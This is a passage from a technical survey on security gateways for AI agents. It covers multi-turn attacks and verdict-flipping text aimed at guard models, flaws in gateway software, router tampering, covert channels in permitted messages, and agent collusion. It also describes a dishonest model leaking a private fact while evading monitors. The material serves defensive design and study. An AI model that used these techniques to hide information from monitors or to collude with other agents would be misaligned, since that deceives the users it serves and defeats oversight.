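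Harmful requests split over several turns are harder to counter because each message may be harmless on its own. *Alignment Is Local* (2026) tested a guardrail on agents that operate graphical interfaces, with users trying to persuade them to do harm. For single requests, the guardrail cut attack success from 76.7% to 37.2% for Qwen3.7-Plus, from 40.1% to 14.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 33.7% to 23.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, and it refused at most 2.2% of harmless requests. Spreading the request over four turns raised attack success with the guardrail by about 20 percentage points for each model. For Claude Opus 4.8 it reached 44.2%, higher than the 33.7% for single requests without the guardrail.

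Guard models can still miss multi-turn attacks when they read the whole conversation. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) tested several guard models, each set to wrongly halt 5% of harmless conversations. The guards missed 31% to 48% of multi-turn attacks written by people and 6% to 46% of those generated by GPT-4.1. WildGuard, the best guard on the generated attacks, missed 5.8% of those but 34.9% of the human-written ones, so a test that uses only generated attacks can overstate how well a guard works. Llama Guard 3 missed 22.1% of the generated attacks without the earlier turns and 42.8% with them.

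Their own system, Conf-Guard, keeps a running score for each conversation and halts the conversation when the score crosses a threshold. The threshold is chosen to stop a given share of a set of known malicious conversations. Because the limit on errors applies to the whole conversation, errors don't accumulate over messages. Conf-Guard missed 19.8% of the human-written attacks at the same rate of false alarms. Its guarantee assumes that new attacks resemble the known ones, and it held in most but not all tests with unfamiliar strategies.

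Thresholds like this must be chosen carefully. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tested detectors that add up risk over a conversation on about 1,000 harmless chats. With suitable thresholds, the detectors flagged between 0% and 20% of the chats. With a threshold taken from an unsuitable dataset, one detector flagged all 120 harmless chats in a sample.

The last class of attack targets the guard model itself with text meant to change its verdict. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) found that such text succeeded up to 73.8% of the time in tests on five models acting as judges. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, cites a benchmark in which changing only the template for the judge's instructions changed robustness by up to 40 percentage points. Restricting the guard's output, as the Language Converter Firewall does for its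 converting model, doesn't solve this, because the output is already as small as possible and the attacker only needs it to be "allow".

### The case for guard models

Defences outside the model have held up better against adaptive attackers than defences inside it. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used an AI attacker that learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds. It tried more than 20,000 attacks on nine configurations and eventually broke every one that relied on the model to protect itself. A filter in ordinary code that checked replies before delivery leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), attacks on defences inside the model almost never succeeded at first, but succeeded over 90% of the time once attackers adapted. Attacks on a defence that checked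 actions from outside the model succeeded 4.2% of the time before attackers adapted and 2.6% after, though only in a small preliminary test.

A gateway should not use code alone. The filter that leaked nothing protected planted secrets, which code can probably recognise far more easily than a paraphrase of a medical history. Code can enforce a limit that someone has stated exactly, but much of what a user wants kept private or left alone has no exact definition. On ACIArena and AgentLeak, the topic judgement was the only boundary check that made a real difference.

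Guard models also do little damage when they fail, if they can only add refusals. An attacker who fools one still faces the same allowlist, spending limit and policy check. The danger is that builders loosen those other rules because they trust the guard.

The models behind the agents are also getting better at resisting prompt injection. The Decoder reports that in a test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. It also reports that they never succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. A guard model that resists injected text this well is more useful than the older guards in many of these studies, but it may still fail to recognise an improper question.

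Above all, detection lets a gateway limit how many times an attacker can try. The 64% figure applies only if the travel company can carry on after being caught up to 19 times. If the gateway instead ends the conversation at the third flagged message, the company can fail at most three times, and its chance of getting something through falls to 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, fewer than 1% of harmless 40-message tasks would reach three flags. Both figures again assume independence, so an honest company that keeps asking a necessary question in a suspicious way could still be cut off. Handing the conversation to the user at the third flag would be safer than ending it. The gateway also has to keep a running count for each verified company across conversations, or an attacker can reset the count by starting a new conversation.

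## Faults in the gateway itself

Allowlists, filters and guard models work only if the gateway checks the same request that the recipient gets. Otherwise, the gateway may approve a harmless request while the recipient acts on a harmful one, and a better policy won't help. Ordinary programming mistakes can cause this mismatch even if no one manipulates a model.

*Enterprise MCP gateway security in practice with agentgateway* (Guan, 2026) describes three such mistakes, all since fixed. Agentgateway is an open-source gateway for MCP, A2A and other traffic, hosted by the Agentic AI Foundation.

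### Arguments that changed the rest of a request

Many web services don't support MCP, so a gateway may translate for them. For example, when an assistant calls a hotel search tool with a city and two dates, the gateway puts these values into an ordinary web request. It places each value in the path, the query string or a header, as specified by a description of the service in OpenAPI, a standard format.

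Agentgateway inserted values into web requests without encoding them, although some characters have a special meaning in a web address. A value supplied as a city name could therefore alter the path or add a parameter or header. The gateway would have approved a hotel search, but the service would have received a different request. This fault resembles SQL injection and can be fixed as reliably, because web requests, unlike prompts, have a fixed grammar.

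Version 0.12.0 encodes the values in paths and query strings so that the service reads them as plain data. It also accepts only headers that the OpenAPI description declares, and prevents arguments from replacing existing or protected headers. The project's advisory, GitHub's *GHSA-V2X6-WWFW-R2RQ* (2026), rates the flaw as moderate and notes that it affected only the translation feature. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-29791* (2026) scores it 4.9 out of 10.

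The mistake is more common than the score suggests. According to Guan, the researcher who reported the fault also found it in three other gateways, Higress, LiteLLM and Unla, although the four projects used different programming languages and web software. Builders should keep every argument inside its declared field and, where possible, run the policy on the finished request, after all translation.

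### A policy that saw only the start of a long message

To check a message, a gateway has to hold it in memory, so most gateways limit how much they hold. Before version 1.4.0, agentgateway gave its policy only the first part of a message that exceeded the limit, with no sign that anything was missing. It then forwarded the whole message. A rule against sending passport numbers would have blocked a short message to the travel company that contained one, but not a long message with the number near the end.

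The mistake was to assume that a policy had read the whole message if it found nothing forbidden. Since version 1.4.0, the policy can use the message body only if the whole body fits within the limit. Otherwise, any rule that refers to the body fails with an error. A separate field still provides the first part of the body for rules that need only that, such as one that identifies a file's type from its opening bytes.

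An error in a deny rule doesn't necessarily block the message, though, because agentgateway treats the failed rule as not matching and moves on. As a result, an old deny rule that nobody has rewritten no longer catches any passport numbers in long messages, whereas before the fix it caught those near the start.

According to agentgateway's *Release notes*, version 1.6 removes this problem for MCP traffic by rejecting any request body over the limit. This follows the rule of blocking whatever the gateway can't read. Some long but harmless messages will then fail, unless the gateway uses more memory to read them. The same release raised the default limit for requests to language models from 2 to 32 mebibytes to make room for long prompts.

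### A session opened under one policy and reused under another

In the older, stateful form of MCP, a client opens a session with a tool server and sends a session identifier with each later request. The gateway uses the identifier to find the connection to that server. Before version 1.4.0, agentgateway took the policy from the current request's route and the connection from the session, without checking that they belonged together. If one route led to a payment tool under a strict policy and another to a weather tool under a loose one, a request on the weather route with the payment session's identifier could reach the payment tool under the weather tool's policy.

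This was the most serious of the three flaws, with a score of 8.1 out of 10. It affected stateful MCP installations with several destinations on different routes. The gateway now records the destination when it opens a session and rejects any later request whose route leads elsewhere. Any gateway that reuses something it saved should confirm that it matches the destination and caller it is now authorising.

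Envoy AI Gateway included the identity of the person who opened a session in the session's identifier, to defend against hijacking. But GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Envoyproxy/Ai-Gateway package* (2026) reports that the gateway never compared this identity with the current caller's when resuming a session, so anyone who obtained the identifier could act in that session.

A gateway can also fail to apply policy changes to sessions that are already open. Agentgateway once evaluated MCP policies only when a session began, so when an administrator withdrew access to a tool, the change took effect only after the session ended. Since version 1.0.0, it has evaluated them on every request, according to that version's *Release notes*.

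The July 2026 revision of MCP removes protocol sessions, and with them this flaw. But Guan points out that logins, rate limits and applications can still keep state. A2A conversations also continue over many messages, so a gateway for the Berlin trip would still need to check saved state.

### Failing open and failing closed

A check can also return no answer, because a field is missing, a service is down or a model runs out of time. A gateway fails open if it then lets the message through, and fails closed if it stops the message.

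Whether a request is allowed can depend on how an administrator phrases a rule. Agentgateway has three kinds of rule, and its *HTTP authorization* explains that a rule the gateway can't evaluate counts as false. For example, the gateway might be unable to evaluate a rule that restricts the payment tool to the travel assistant if a request's login token doesn't name an agent.

| Kind of rule | What the administrator wrote | What happens to the request |
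|---|---|---|
| Deny | Block if the agent is not the travel assistant | Passes, unless another rule stops it |
| Require | Continue only if the agent is the travel assistant | Blocked |
| Allow | Permit if the agent is the travel assistant | Blocked, unless another allow rule permits it |

The three rules give the same result whenever the token names an agent. They differ when the name is missing because "false" means that a deny rule doesn't block the request and an allow rule doesn't permit it. If a policy contains only deny rules, agentgateway passes every request they don't match, including those for which it couldn't evaluate a rule.

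Agentgateway's *Authorization* therefore advises against deny rules in most cases and recommends require rules instead. An administrator who must use a deny rule should base it on something every request has, such as its path. This advice is sound for any gateway. The rule "pay only confirmed accounts" is safer than "don't pay unconfirmed accounts" because it blocks the payment if the payee's details are missing.

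The same choice arises when the gateway relies on another service. Before version 1.0.0, agentgateway skipped the authorisation check and let every request through if the outside service an administrator had configured for it was missing. It now rejects every request until someone corrects the setting. Version 1.6 made a similar change for guards run by outside providers. If one fails while checking a reply that is still arriving, agentgateway now rejects the content unless an administrator has chosen the old behaviour.

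Failing closed can also cause problems. If the gateway blocks the travel company's confirmation after the assistant has paid, the assistant may treat the payment as failed and pay again. Holding the message until the check works again would be better than discarding it, and a single-use payment approval would prevent the second charge.

It seems reasonable for a gateway to fail closed for payments, emails and anything that contains personal data, since these are hard to undo once sent. For a hotel search that contains only a city and two dates, it could fall back on simpler checks. If its guard model is down, it could pass messages that fit a structured protocol and hold free text.

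### What an attacker gains from the gateway

Even a gateway that works properly concentrates risk, because it reads private messages from every agent it protects and often holds the credentials for the services those agents use.

API routers forward agents' requests to the companies that run language models. In *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain that these routers, like most gateways, decrypt what they forward, so they hold the prompts, credentials, tool results and proposed tool calls in plain text. A malicious operator can copy the credentials or change a tool call, and the agent can't detect the change. The operator can also limit the changes to chosen circumstances, so an auditor who sends test requests may find nothing wrong. Xie and colleagues cite an earlier measurement study that found real cases of abuse.

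*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) distinguishes this from prompt injection. The router can change a harmless reply from the model before the agent acts on it, so making the model more resistant to manipulation doesn't help.

He, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks*, measured how far an intermediary can mislead a group of agents only by changing messages. They intercepted the messages to one agent in each group and did not alter the agents. The groups answered science questions or wrote code, and the attacker tried to make them refuse the task or produce a particular wrong result. The attacker succeeded in more than 40% of attempts in every main test and more than 70% in most. When each agent passed its work to the next in a chain, the success rate was between 77% and 99%.

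These agents ran on GPT-4o, so current models may resist such attacks better. But He et al. also found that a stronger model made the attacker more successful, and a compromised gateway could alter every agent's messages, not just one agent's.

Restricting what each agent is supposed to produce gave some protection. ChatDev, a system of agents that write software, fixes the goal and output of each phase. Attacks that altered messages to its two most senior agents never succeeded, but attacks that altered messages to its chief technology officer or programmer succeeded 45% to 69% of the time.

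An attacker can also compromise a gateway through its software supply chain. LiteLLM, one of the gateways with the translation fault, is a widely used package for connecting applications to language models. In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions that stole credentials and opened a back door, according to the OECD's *Malicious LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromises AI Developer Systems* (2026). The stolen credentials included cloud credentials, server login keys and the secrets of Kubernetes, a system for running software on groups of machines, according to Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys*. Developers noticed because a bug in the malicious code crashed their computers, so a more careful attacker might have gone undetected for longer.

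The attackers compromised the package and stole secrets from the machines that installed it. They are not known to have altered traffic through running gateways. Software that connects to many services tends to run where it can access many credentials, which makes it an attractive target.

### Outages and overload

If every message has to pass through one gateway that blocks traffic when it fails, an outage stops every agent. Running several copies protects against a broken machine, but a bad configuration can spread to all of them. According to *Authorization*, agentgateway denies all traffic if an administrator writes allow rules about login tokens but forgets to turn on token checking. This mistake would be easy to miss because agentgateway still reports the policy as accepted. Trying each change on one copy first would limit the damage.

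A hostile agent can also use up the gateway's capacity to inspect messages. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *From Shield to Target* that specially written text can make a guard model reason far longer than usual, which delays every agent that shares the guard.

Suppose a guard can check ten messages at once and normally takes one second for each, so it handles ten messages a second. The average number of checks in progress is the rate at which messages arrive multiplied by the time each one takes. If a hostile company's messages take 60 seconds each, one every six seconds is enough to fill the guard:

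(1/6 message per second) × 60 seconds = 10 checks in progress

If each check is capped at five seconds, the company would need to send two messages a second to have the same effect, which is easier to notice. But the gateway then needs a rule for messages whose checks time out. Zhou and colleagues note that failing open lets the attacker past the guard, while failing closed denies service to honest users. They also found that more capable guard models could be even slower, because they followed the misleading text more closely.

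This dilemma is less severe if the gateway limits each counterpart separately. If one company may occupy only two of the ten places, the other eight remain free for everyone else. The gateway can then fail closed for the company whose messages time out, and only the booking with that company is affected. Agentgateway added rate limits per user or key in version 1.6, although limiting the number of messages doesn't fully solve the problem when some take 60 times as long as others.

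It also helps to start with the checks that need the least computation. Google's Agent Gateway does this, according to Google Cloud's *Delegate authorization with Service Extensions*, so an unauthorised caller can't occupy the content scanners.

### A core small enough to check

All three of agentgateway's faults were in deterministic code, so replacing guard models with fixed rules wouldn't have prevented them. Having less code helps because people can examine all of it, which is one of the old requirements for a reference monitor.

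Xie and colleagues built a router called AEGIS on this principle. Only the part that carries messages runs in a hardware enclave, an area of the processor that the machine's operator can't read or alter. That part is 851 lines long, and accounts, scheduling and billing remain outside it. Before sending anything, the user's software asks the enclave for a signed fingerprint of the code it is running and compares it with the fingerprint of the audited code. If they differ, the software sends nothing.

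AEGIS blocked all four kinds of attack that Xie and colleagues tried, each of which had succeeded against an ordinary router. It added about six milliseconds to each request. To test whether the code was easy to audit, Xie and colleagues planted ten violations of its security rules. One AI coding agent found eight of them, and another found all ten.

The fingerprint proves which code is running, but not that the code is free of faults. The operator can still see the length and timing of messages, and the design doesn't protect against a dishonest model provider or physical attacks on the processor.

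AEGIS has an easier job than an agent gateway because it forwards every message unchanged. A gateway that turns a street address into "Paris area" has to read and rewrite messages, and its guard models are far too large to audit line by line. It still seems worthwhile to have a small core that holds the payment key, the allowlist and the spending limit, and makes the final decision on the finished request. Translation and guard models would run outside the core without any keys. An attacker who took over one of those outer parts could read or distort the messages it handled but could not make a payment that broke the core's rules.

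### Separate keys and limited logs

Dividing a gateway into parts adds little protection if one key gives access to all of them. GitLab's *GHSA-g53w-w6mj-hrpp* (2026) describes a flaw in Kuadrant's MCP Gateway that let anyone with a single shared value skip the session check and choose where their request went. The source code contained a default for this value. Envoy AI Gateway had a related weakness because its default settings let attackers forge session identifiers.

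A gateway should not start until its operator has supplied new keys, and it should use a different key for each job. For the Berlin trip, the key that signs sessions shouldn't also authorise payments. Short-lived, single-payment tokens like AGENTCAP's would limit the loss further. The gateway must still obtain those tokens, so the part that issues them should run on a separate system.

Logs create another store of private data. If a gateway records every message in full, its log will contain the medication list it kept from the travel company. AEGIS reports only token counts, status and response times to its operator. Administrators of an agent gateway need more than that, because they have to find out why it blocked a legitimate booking or allowed a bad one.

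A reasonable compromise is for the gateway to record the time, the two agents, the rule that applied, the decision, and whether it read the whole message. Agentgateway 1.6 can report a result for every guard that ran, including those that allowed the message, so a missing result can show that a check never ran. If investigators need the message text, the gateway could store it in an encrypted form that the gateway can't decrypt, and delete it after a few weeks.

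### Several independent gateways

A second gateway could catch forbidden requests that the first one misses. If each misses 5% of them independently, only 0.25% get past both, but if the two share the same fault, 5% still get past both. The translation flaw in four separately built gateways suggests that this independence is hard to achieve.

Two gateways can also create a fault that neither has alone. In JSON-RPC, the message format that MCP uses, field names that differ only in capital letters are different fields. Envoy AI Gateway didn't follow this rule, and according to GitLab's *GHSA-4gph-2hhr-5mwg* (2026), it could alter a message in a way that bypassed another layer's security controls. An earlier gateway might approve a message, and the recipient might then get a different one. To prevent this, each gateway should reject messages that don't follow the format exactly, and the strictest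 content check should come last, after anything that might rewrite the message.

A second gateway also gives attackers another place to read private messages and adds another point of failure. If each gateway is available 99.9% of the time and fails independently, a message that needs both will get through about 99.8% of the time. Expected downtime roughly doubles, from about 8.8 hours a year to 17.5.

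A different kind of check is probably better than a second copy of the same kind. For example, the traveller's bank could issue a payment card for this trip with a €2,000 limit. The bank doesn't read the agents' messages or run the gateway's software, so a translation fault or a stolen session identifier wouldn't raise the limit. But the card can't protect the medication list, because the bank has no part in that exchange.

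## What a correctly working gateway cannot prevent

Even if the gateway has no faults and every message and payment passes through it, the travel company can still lie about a room, a disloyal assistant can still pass on the traveller's secrets, and nobody on the user's side can tell what the company does with the data it receives. Better code doesn't remove these limits, because they come from what a gateway can observe.

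### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who gives private data to a program that belongs to someone else. The customer wants the program to do its job without passing the data to the program's owner. The computer can stop the program from writing files for its owner or sending messages, but the owner still has to get a copy of the bill, and the program could encode some of the data in the amount. Restricting the form of the bill reduces the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but not to zero.

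Isolating the service from every other program would solve the problem, but Lampson considered this impractical. A more practical approach, called masking, lets the customer determine everything the service's owner receives. The customer works out the bill from published prices, and the service can accept or reject it, as a supplier does with a purchase order. On the Berlin trip, fixed code could choose the cheapest room that meets the traveller's requirements, so the choice couldn't carry a message from the assistant, but the user would lose the assistant's judgement about which room is nicer.

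### Rules that a monitor can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) considers monitors that only watch a program's steps and stop the program before a forbidden one. It shows that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing never happens. A violation of such a rule can always be detected from a single run after a finite number of steps.

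| Rule for the Berlin trip | Can a monitor enforce it exactly? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Payments never total more than €2,000 | Yes | The monitor can stop the payment that would break the limit |
| The assistant sends the company nothing after reading the medical record | Yes | The order of events settles it |
| The company eventually answers every request | No | An answer might always come later, though a deadline would let the monitor detect a breach |
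| Messages to the company reveal nothing about the medical record | No | It depends on what the assistant would have written if the record had been different |

To see why the last rule fails, suppose the assistant asks for a ground-floor room. If it would have asked for one regardless of the medical record, the company learns nothing about the record. If it asks only because the record mentions a bad knee, the company learns something. The message is the same in both cases, so the gateway can't tell them apart by reading it.

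A monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as the one in the second row, but that rule would also block harmless messages, as the labels in FIDES do.

Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages*, tested how much a monitor can miss. A small language model read incident reports and wrote short messages, which a fixed program used to send each incident down one of 16 routes. Each report also contained a private yes-or-no fact that the routing didn't need. A dishonest version of the model let an outsider recover this fact in all 8,192 test rounds. The program still routed 98.60% of incidents correctly with the dishonest version, compared with 98.90% with the honest one.

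Monitors that looked for unusual structure, characters or wording did no better than chance. A monitor given the dishonest sender's method for choosing messages scored 0.972 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) when it judged 16 messages together. Against another dishonest sender, which revealed the fact in 97.7% of rounds, the same monitor scored 0.540. Pandey and colleagues also proved that an honest and a dishonest sender can produce exactly the same pattern of messages and task results. When that happens, collecting more messages doesn't help the monitor.

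### How much a permitted message can carry

A gateway that can't detect hidden information can still limit how much of it fits into the traffic. If a sender is free to choose among N permitted messages, each message can convey at most

log₂ N bits

If a structured protocol lets the assistant ask about one of 16 hotel offers each turn, each choice can carry log₂ 16 = 4 bits. Eight turns can carry 32 bits, enough to distinguish about 4.3 billion possibilities. There are only a billion nine-digit numbers, so eight ordinary questions about hotels could carry a nine-digit passport number.

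This requires a sender inside the user's system that has the number and cooperates with the recipient, who must know how to interpret the choices. The sender might be an assistant that an attacker has taken over, or one whose provider secretly works with the travel company. According to *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, such channels are typically a side effect of trusted software working properly. A hostile program usually has to be inside the system to exploit them, though a few kinds can be exploited without one.

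A sender that also has to do its job well may be able to leak much less than log₂ N bits per message. Pandey and colleagues replaced the free-text messages in their experiment with 17 fixed ones, one for each route and one for rejection. A choice among 17 messages can carry about four bits, but only one message was right for each incident, so the sender could reveal the private fact only by making routing errors. An outsider's success at recovering the fact fell from 100% to 49.95%, no better than a coin toss, and no routing decision changed. At the error rate they observed, each message could reveal at most 0.028 bits about the private fact.

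A hotel search gives a dishonest assistant more room, because several offers may suit the traveller equally well. The gateway can reduce this freedom, but each reduction has a cost:

| What the assistant can choose | Most it can carry | Restriction | What remains | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The order of ten hotels in a list | 21.8 bits | Always sort by price | 0 bits | The assistant can't put its preferred hotel first |
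| A price limit in whole euros, up to €2,000 | 11.0 bits | Use steps of €100 | 4.3 bits | The company gets a less precise limit |
| The minute within an hour when it replies | 5.9 bits | Reply only on the hour | 0 bits | Replies can be almost an hour late |
| One of 16 offers in each of eight turns | 32 bits | Allow only three turns | 12 bits | There is less room to negotiate |

*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes a filter for outgoing messages that combines several such restrictions. The filter rewrites each message into a standard form (canonicalisation). It also gives each destination a budget of suspicious bits that refills at a set rate, and delays or blocks further suspicious messages when the budget runs out. Random delays reduce how much an agent can reveal through timing, but only a fixed sending schedule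 removes that channel. Even then, Metere notes, an agent can always reveal one bit by choosing whether to send anything.

Metere reports that the filter removed all measurable capacity from every channel tested except one involving images. But Metere chose the 15 ways of hiding information used in the test, so it doesn't establish how the filter would perform against others.

### Why one bit can be enough

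Limiting the assistant to 12 bits protects a passport number but not a yes-or-no fact, such as whether the traveller has a particular illness. Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* that this matters more with AI agents than with ordinary programs. An ordinary program has no reason to leak the most damaging part of a record, but two agents that can reason may both recognise which fact would do the most harm and use the remaining capacity to convey it.

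According to Schroeder de Witt, a limit on capacity therefore limits harm only if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The sender doesn't choose strategically what to leak.
- The agents share too little understanding to settle on the same harmful fact.
- The remaining capacity is below the entropy of the most harmful fact, meaning the average amount of information in its answer.

The last condition is easy to meet for long secrets but very hard for short ones. A nine-digit passport number has about 30 bits of entropy if every number is equally likely. If 1% of travellers have the illness, the entropy of whether a given traveller has it is only 0.08 bits, far less than the one bit an agent can reveal by sending or withholding a message.

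Schroeder de Witt gives an argument but no experiment, so it is unclear how readily current agents would do this. Still, capacity limits seem to protect yes-or-no secrets poorly. It is safer to keep such secrets from any agent that talks to the company, as the Data Abstraction Firewall is meant to do.

### What proofs about content filters establish

Several mathematical results establish limits on what filters can do when they judge the meaning of text. These results depend heavily on their assumptions, and none proves that filters are useless.

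In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) studied semantic censorship, or blocking text because of its meaning. Models can write programs, and no algorithm can determine what every possible program will do when it runs, so no filter can correctly judge all programs by their behaviour. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that this result doesn't strictly apply to real systems, which have limited memory and output length.

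They proved another result that does cover short outputs. It assumes that a model can re-encode its output in any way the user asks, and that the filter doesn't know which codes the recipient can read. Any harmless-looking message could then be a forbidden one in code, so a filter that must never pass a forbidden message has to block everything. No gateway filter can therefore guarantee the safety of free text between two agents that are working together. A filter could still catch a medication list that a careless assistant writes in plain English.

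Glukhov and colleagues suggest restricting a model to a list of approved outputs. This avoids the problem but makes the model less useful, and a recipient may still be able to combine several permitted outputs into something forbidden.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) shows when a filter can block every forbidden text and pass every permitted one. If a model can produce any finite text, such a filter exists exactly when some algorithm can decide whether a text breaks the policy. If no such algorithm exists, any filter that blocks all forbidden texts must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

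Those permitted texts may hardly ever occur, however. Amer and colleagues show that, for any policy and any fixed pattern of use, there is a filter that blocks everything forbidden and wrongly blocks as small a share of messages as its owner wants. But no general method can construct that filter for every policy, and because the result assumes a fixed pattern of use, it doesn't cover attackers who adapt.

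*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that someone could build a model and write harmful prompts for it that no filter much faster than the model could distinguish from harmless prompts. It also proves that some harmful outputs can escape a filter that runs for longer than the model. Both results assume that certain cryptographic puzzles take a long time to solve, and both concern specially constructed models, which Ball and colleagues admit may behave in contrived ways. The proofs are a reason not to rely on a small, fast guard model to protect a much more capable agent, but they don't show how often such a guard would fail.

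Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, studied filters that rewrite prompts before a model reads them. They proved that such a filter can't have all three of these properties:

- It gives similar prompts similar rewrites.
- It leaves every safe prompt unchanged.
- It makes every result safe.

The proof treats prompts as points in a continuous space, where safe prompts shade gradually into unsafe ones. A filter that leaves every safe prompt unchanged and rewrites similar prompts in similar ways must also leave some prompts on the boundary unchanged. The theorem doesn't cover filters that block messages, check outputs or ask a person, so an agent gateway can avoid this limit by doing any of these.

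Bhatt and colleagues proved that, for finite sets of prompts, a filter that leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes all others safe must turn some different prompts into the same prompt. The Language Converter Firewall relies on this loss of information when it reduces a plain offer and a pushy one to the same fields.

Amer and colleagues also proved that a monitor able to observe and stop every action can perfectly enforce a ban on listed actions. The monitor can wait until an agent attempts a banned action, so it doesn't have to predict what a message will lead the agent to do. This supports placing the independent policy check at the payment.

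### False data in valid fields

The company's reply may follow the required format, carry a valid signature and still list a three-star hotel as four-star. To detect false claims like this, the gateway has to consult a source outside the conversation. It could look up the rating in an official register, or ask the hotel whether the company has rooms to sell.

Checking the company's claims against another source works only if that source is independent. A comparison site may just repeat information the company supplied. Each enquiry also reveals the traveller's plans to someone else. And no source can confirm today that the company will pay a refund next month.

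A company's reputation gives some indication of whether it will keep its promises. The gateway's provider could record how often each company's offers matched what travellers found on arrival. But a dishonest company can start again under a new name, or behave well on cheap bookings and then cheat on an expensive one.

The company has a reason to be truthful because it may be liable to compensate the traveller for a lie. Lampson pointed out that a customer who receives wrong results can use them as evidence for a claim. A signed offer in the gateway's log would also serve as evidence, because the company couldn't easily deny having made it. But the traveller still has to discover the lie, and pursuing a company in another country may cost more than the room.

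### Refusals that reveal something

Refusing to answer can reveal the answer. Suppose the company asks every traveller whether they have a heart condition. If the assistant refuses to answer only when the traveller has one, every refusal confirms it.

A less consistent pattern of refusals also reveals information. Suppose 10% of travellers have the condition, and the assistant refuses for 90% of them and for 20% of the others. Among 1,000 travellers, it will refuse for 90 with the condition and 180 without it. The company can then infer that a traveller whose assistant refuses has a 33% chance of having the condition, up from 10%.

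*Disclosure Begets Disclosure* measured this effect with simulated users who had personal details drawn from US census data and instructions not to state them. Users without health insurance declined to discuss insurance 14 percentage points more often than insured users, and non-citizens declined to discuss citizenship 19 points more often than citizens. A model tried to guess the users' details from the record of their conversations. A refusal shifted its next guess towards the sensitive answer by 33 points for insurance, 30 for citizenship, and between 11 and 21 for disability, unemployment and low income.

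Database researchers deal with a similar problem by deciding whether to refuse a question based only on what the questioner already knows, without looking at the true answer, so the refusal reveals nothing new. A gateway could likewise refuse the question about heart conditions for every traveller, with the same words and after the same delay. Otherwise, the gateway might pause to consult the user only when the record contained something sensitive, and the pause would reveal that.

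Uniform refusal disadvantages healthy travellers, who can't say they are healthy and may lose a discount or a place on a diving trip. It also works best when one provider applies it to many users. If most assistants answer the question, the company may still draw conclusions about the users of the few that don't.

When the company has a real need to know, a trusted third party can sometimes answer instead. For example, a doctor could certify that a traveller is fit to dive without describing any medical history. But a traveller who can't produce the certificate reveals much the same thing as one who refuses to answer. The law could forbid companies from asking certain questions or penalising people who refuse to answer, but it would be hard to prove that a refusal caused a higher price.

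### Collusion between agents

Agents collude when they secretly work together against the user's interests. The user's assistant might collude with the travel company, or outside agents that appear to compete might collude with one another. For example, three hotels' agents could agree to quote high prices. The gateway would receive three ordinary offers, each under €2,000, and no single message would break a rule. Companies could also pool what each has learned about the traveller.

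The gateway can compare the offers with one another and with prices from an independent source. Three unusually high offers are a reason to suspect collusion but do not prove it, because a trade fair could also raise prices. The gateway has no access to the messages in which the hotels made their agreement.

Schroeder de Witt predicts that collusion will become harder to control as models improve. Better models make better monitors, but they are also better at coordinating and at communicating in ways that monitors can't detect. Schroeder de Witt thinks the second effect matters more.

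Strong identity checks can make collusion harder to investigate. An inspector might test for it by posing as a willing partner, but the test fails if the agents can verify that the inspector isn't who it claims to be. A gateway still needs those checks to keep out impostors, so inspectors may need help from a company whose agent the others already trust.

Schroeder de Witt suggests relying more on incentives and less on monitoring. Competition law and the threat of compensation claims can make price-fixing unprofitable if investigators can find evidence and identify the people behind the agents. Reputation is a weaker incentive because colluding companies can recommend one another. It may also help users to buy the assistant and the gateway from different suppliers, so that one dishonest supplier doesn't control both.

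### What an opaque agent does with the data

The company's agent may misuse the traveller's details, for example to set a higher price, while sending the assistant messages that look normal. Boundary checks like those of Kachuee and colleagues wouldn't detect this. They also depend on a trusted system that carries the messages and lets the guardrails observe them.

A sandbox, a restricted environment for running software, could prevent some misuse. The user's side or a neutral host would run the company's agent on its own computers and block any connection the booking didn't need. This is demanding because, under Lampson's rules for confinement, a confined program must keep no memory between calls, and any program it calls must be trusted or confined too.

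A travel agent can't easily meet those conditions. It needs current prices from hotels, and the chosen hotel has to receive the booking. The company may also refuse to hand over software that contains its pricing methods. It might be more practical for the company to supply a list of rooms and prices, which the assistant searches on the traveller's side. The company would then learn only which room the traveller booked, but the prices could be out of date and the assistant couldn't negotiate.

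Liability is less effective against hidden misuse than against lies because a leak generally leaves no sign that it happened, as Lampson noted. The user's side can create some evidence by giving each company a different email address. If a stranger writes to the address that only the travel company received, the company probably passed it on or lost it. But a company that used a health detail to set its own prices would leave no such trace.

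## Testing a gateway and keeping its rules current

A gateway can't detect everything a travel company's agent might do, so its builders need to measure how well it handles the threats they chose to cover. They need to test it before real travellers depend on it, and again whenever a rule or model changes.

### The order of work

It makes sense to begin with tests that take little effort and give definite answers. Measuring a guard model's accuracy is pointless if messages can bypass it.

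| Stage | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Write the policy as testable statements | Two people can agree on whether a message breaks a rule | Whether the rules are the right ones |
| Look for traffic that avoids the gateway | The routes that testers tried are closed | Routes nobody thought of |
| Plant marked data | No exact copy of the marked data got out | Paraphrases |
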